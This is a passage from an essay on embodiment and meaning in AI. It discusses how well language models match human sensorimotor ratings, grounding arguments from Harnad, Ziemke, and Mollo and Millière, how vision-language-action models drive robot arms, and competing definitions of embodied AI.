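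| Type of scale | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 16 of 28 comparisons | 7 of 7 scales |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 comparisons | 4 of 6 scales |
| Motor | 2 of 20 comparisons | 2 of 5 scales |

Xu and colleagues also combined all the scales of each type and compared how similar each pair of words was for a model and for a person. They combined the scales because similarity depends on several at once. Pasta and roses both smell, but people consider pasta more like noodles than like roses because its look and taste also count. For the two OpenAI models, agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the seven general scales, but it was about 0.21 lower for movement. Google's models did markedly worse on both.

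GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone. Xu and colleagues found that the newer model of each pair improved most on scales closely related to vision, as would be expected if images help. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and about 26% in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The models in each pair also differed in other ways that the companies hadn't fully disclosed, so the pattern suggests that images helped but doesn't prove it.

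Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcomed the study as a way to separate what people learn through language from what they learn through their bodies. But Xu and colleagues recognise two possible explanations for the poor results on movement. Knowledge of movement may depend on having a body, or people may write less about which muscles they use, in which case a model could learn more if people wrote more about it.

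Other work gives some support to this possibility. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's performance. Qiu (2025) reports that human-like concepts can emerge from language prediction alone, and that a model's representations match people's judgements and patterns of brain activity. The models' scores in the 2025 study may therefore not be a fixed limit on what models can learn from text.

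These results are weaker evidence about first-hand meaning. Someone born without a sense of smell can learn that other people rate roses as strongly scented. Similarly, a model that learns from ratings that people associate "swing" with the torso will score higher, although it has never moved a torso. The study does support a more modest claim, which Ziemke also favoured, that bodily experience contributes to human concepts. Cojocariu would say it can't support more than this, because no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of language.

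### Learning from recordings and learning by acting

Harnad still thinks that language models lack a direct connection between words and things. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) uses a dialogue with GPT-4 to try to explain why they nevertheless do so well. He suggests that language itself has regularities that become useful only when a model learns from an enormous amount of it. The published version says that people's sensorimotor grounding also lets them combine words into statements that are true or false. For Harnad, better conversation alone won't produce grounding, which is consistent with his demand for a robot that can pass T3.

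Engineers can connect a language model to images. Sendra-Arranz and colleagues wanted robots on another planet to name things that no human language has a word for. They simulated agents that each combined a language model with a memory and CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Two agents at a time received the same computer-generated picture of an unfamiliar creature, rock or artefact, and each produced an invented word for it. If the words differed, the agents revised their vocabularies according to each one's confidence. Populations of up to 20 agents reached at least 95% agreement on words for up to ten pictures. The average number of rounds needed rose from 16 for two agents with three pictures to 4,572 for 20 agents with ten pictures.

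These words did not come from any existing text, so the pooled experience of human authors can't fully explain how the agents came to use them. But the agents only named pictures, and Ziemke and Sharkey had already criticised Steels and Vogt's robots for only naming things. Mollo and Millière also doubt that CLIP's own states are about the world, because it was trained only to match pictures to captions.

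In the 2023 version of their paper, Mollo and Millière imagine a model that receives far more than pictures. Millions of people have an implant from birth that records everything they sense and every movement they make, and a network learns from these recordings to predict the next few seconds. It would connect the word "football" with the look of a ball, the sound of a kick and the movement of a leg. But they point out that the network would still be learning from people's encounters with the world rather than its own, much as a language model does, though in far more detail.

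Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues think it matters greatly whether a system only learns from such data or also acts. A passive learner may notice that open umbrellas and wet streets go together, but an active one can open an umbrella on a dry day and see that the street stays dry. They argue that living things constantly test their expectations this way because they have to control the interactions that keep them alive, whereas generative AI learns passively.

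They argue that acting helps a learner distinguish causes from coincidences, and that a robot can do this without being alive. A language model can also learn a good deal about causes from written accounts of other people's experiments. They also argue that staying alive gives a learner a reason to care about the results of its actions, which neither a robot's experiments nor a better model of the world would provide.

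### From a camera image to a movement

The simplest way to give a language model a body is to have it send instructions to a robot that can already carry them out. In a system called SayCan, the language model breaks a request into steps, such as finding a sponge and picking it up, and separate software performs them. The language model learns nothing from whether the robot succeeds. Mollo and Millière therefore hold that its states are no better grounded than they were without the robot.

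A vision-language-action model produces the movements itself. Models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA start as networks that have learned from text and images, and developers then train them on recordings of robots at work. Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put an apple in a bowl. In outline, the following happens:

1. A camera takes a picture. The model divides it into small patches and represents each patch as vectors. It does the same with the words of the instruction.
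2. The network combines the two, so that the word "apple" affects which parts of the picture influence the next movement.
3. The model produces a short series of tokens, as it would when writing. Here each token is a number from 0 to 255 that stands for one part of a movement, such as how far the hand should go forward, how much it should turn or how wide the gripper should open.
4. Software converts the numbers into distances and angles. If the forward scale runs from −5 to +5 centimetres, for example, 128 means roughly no movement and 192 means about 2.5 centimetres forward.
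5. A conventional controller works out how the motors in the joints must turn to move the hand that far.
6. The camera takes another picture, and the process repeats until the apple is in the bowl.

Some newer models skip the tokens and generate a short stretch of smooth movement at once.

The recordings often come from people who operate the robot by remote control. Training adjusts the model until it moves the robot as the operators did in similar situations. What the model learned earlier from the internet can help the robot respond correctly to an object that never appeared in the recordings.

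These models fit Mollo and Millière's account better than SayCan does. In their 2026 summary, they write that some internal states of models such as Google's Gemini Robotics survive training because they help the robot produce a particular result in the world. This is clearest when the robot practises and its own successes guide the training. When it only imitates an operator, training selects for doing what the operator did, and is connected with success only through the operator's actions.

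*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, ranks robots on six levels, from 0, where a person controls every movement, to 5, where a robot can work anywhere without technical help. It places vision-language-action models at level 3. They can follow ordinary language, carry out tasks with several steps and cope with unfamiliar objects and arrangements, but a person must be ready to step in when the robot asks. Level 4 requires a robot to work unattended for long periods across a broad range of tasks, and the survey found no evidence that any robot had done so.

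One reason is that small errors accumulate. If the hand ends up slightly to the left of where an operator would have put it, the next picture differs slightly from those in the recordings, so the next movement is likely to be worse. Even if every step succeeded 99% of the time and errors didn't affect each other, a task with 50 steps would succeed only about 61% of the time. According to the survey, these models also can't yet diagnose a mistake on the spot and recover from it.

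Researchers have also tried to train one controller for many bodies. The RT-X project pooled recordings from more than twenty kinds of robot, and a model trained on all of them often did better on a particular robot than one trained only on that robot's recordings. Some of what a controller learns is therefore not specific to one body. This challenges strong versions of the claim that thinking depends on the details of a body, but the challenge is limited because most of the robots were arms with grippers and so had similar bodies.

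### What counts as embodied AI now

The survey defines embodied intelligence as a closed loop of perception, thinking and action in the physical world. It adds that a body's shape, senses and motors constrain what an agent can do, and that agents learn by exploring instead of passively taking in data. Brooks wanted something close to this in the 1980s. By this standard, a controller that has learned only from the internet and recordings of human operators is not a very good example of embodied intelligence, even though it runs a robot.

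Fung, Bachrach and colleagues at Meta (2025) use the term much more broadly. In *Embodied AI Agents*, they call an agent embodied if it has a "visual, virtual, or physical form" that lets it learn from and interact with its user and surroundings. This includes animated characters on a screen and the AI in smart glasses. It excludes web agents with no visual form, as well as robots that people steer remotely or program in advance.

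| Case | Fung and colleagues | *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* | Organismic embodiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without a visual form | No | No | No |
| Animated character on a screen | Yes | No | No |
| AI in smart glasses | Yes, from the wearer's point of view | Unclear, since the wearer does most of the acting | Only the wearer |
| Robot that a person steers remotely | No | Only as the lowest level of autonomy | Only the operator |
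| Robot with a vision-language-action model | Yes | Yes | No |

Under Meta's definition, a company can turn a chatbot into an embodied agent by giving it a face. This fits one of the purposes Fung and colleagues mention, since they report that people trust agents more when they have a visible form. In Ziemke's terms, the face gives the chatbot a body like an organism's, and perhaps a social one, but the program behind it may be unchanged.

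The smart glasses are a stranger case because the body that sees the kitchen and stirs the soup belongs to the wearer, who also bears the consequences if the soup burns. Fung and colleagues nevertheless support their approach by paraphrasing the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty as holding that "I am not in my body, I am my body".

Neither definition covers whether a system maintains itself, or whether its body and surroundings have shaped each other. That is reasonable for engineers who want to classify products, and Ziemke recognised several legitimate uses of the word. But it means progress in "embodied AI" is not automatically progress towards the kind of embodiment he thought necessary for meaning.

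### What success at a task can settle

Several claims in this debate were partly predictions about what machines would be able to do. Brooks reasoned that language would be fairly simple once a system could move about and stay alive. Engineers have produced fluent language first, while robots still need human help with household tasks. Brooks was right that movement is hard, but a system evidently doesn't need to master it before it can use language, at least if it can learn from billions of sentences by people who have.

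Ziemke wrote that we could hardly expect a robot without a hand to understand the phrase "grasping an idea". A language model has no hands, but it can explain the phrase, use it correctly and translate it. Someone can still argue that the model doesn't really understand the phrase, but they need a reason other than its performance.

Ziemke's advice to let systems develop instead of designing every mechanism has held up rather well. No one chose the individual connections in a language model or wrote rules for how a robot should pick up an apple. But developers chose the networks, the data and the robots' bodies, and the systems reached this level of ability without anything like evolution. The results therefore support Shaw's milder reading of Ziemke, that learning is a good way to build AI but evolution and a long bodily history are not the only way.

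They also count against the idea that a body designed by people severely limits what a robot can do. A recording of an operator folding a shirt with a pair of robot arms shows that the arms are good enough for that task. If a model then fails with them, the fault probably lies in the controller or its training. A body might still set limits on harder tasks, for instance if its fingers can't feel when cloth begins to slip.

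None of this shows whether folding the shirt matters to the robot. The operators folded shirts because that was their job, the company wanted a robot it could sell, and the owner wants to put the laundry away. A robot that folded every shirt perfectly would serve these purposes better without acquiring a purpose of its own. The robot's failures don't support Ziemke's view either, since many predators miss their prey more often than they catch it, and catching it still matters to them.
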